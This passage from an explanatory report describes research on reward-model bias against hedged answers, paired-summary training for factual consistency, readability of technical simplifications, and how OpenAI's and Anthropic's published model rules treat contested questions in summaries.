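Developers can also correct the reward. Fein and colleagues found the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged from direct answers, then removed it. The bias shrank in all five reward models, while their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The change did not make the models favor hedging in every case. When a model ranked the plain answers correctly, it still scored the direct version higher than the hedged one.

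Dierking and colleagues restored much of their one-sided models' ability to follow the other side on request by training them only to identify which answer expressed which value. The models mostly kept their default behaviour, so a developer could give a model a preferred default without making it unable to represent other positions. The two-copy training also suggests that targeted training can help, since it improved answers after accepted changes of mind, though it did little for rejected proposals.

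Developers could adapt a method from Ye and colleagues, who trained on pairs of nearly identical summaries so that the model would learn from the factual difference instead of the style. For BART on news articles, AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency, was 86.6 with very similar pairs and 72.0 with dissimilar ones. Developers could build pairs that are equally short and readable, where one summary has "may have brought in more students" and the other has "has brought in more students", and always reward the first. They could also build pairs where only one summary includes an objection, and reward that one. The method is untested on hedges and dissent.

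Im and Färber's study gives a rough idea of how much restoring technical terms reduces readability. Computer scientists edited 47 of the model's simplifications and put back terms such as "computational lexicon". The edited versions scored at a US school grade of 13.0 on a standard readability formula, compared with 12.1 for the model's. The difference is small, but the original readers did not rate the edited versions, so nobody knows whether they would have found them harder.

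### Developers' rules on contested questions

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including how they should handle disagreement. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say the assistant should by default describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution says Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, but that this doesn't justify false balance.

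These rules suit a synthesis of conflicting studies, where the summary has to present a dispute. They work poorly for a summary of one person's argument, because adding the other side would misrepresent the writer. The model has to distinguish between speaking for itself and reporting someone else's view.

Whether a model follows written rules also depends on what its training rewards. Raters who compare two summaries without seeing the source can tell which sounds more balanced, but not which is closer to the source. To reward faithful summaries, a developer would have to give raters the source and ask them to mark down any summary that drops a relevant hedge or objection, which takes much longer than judging how well a summary reads.
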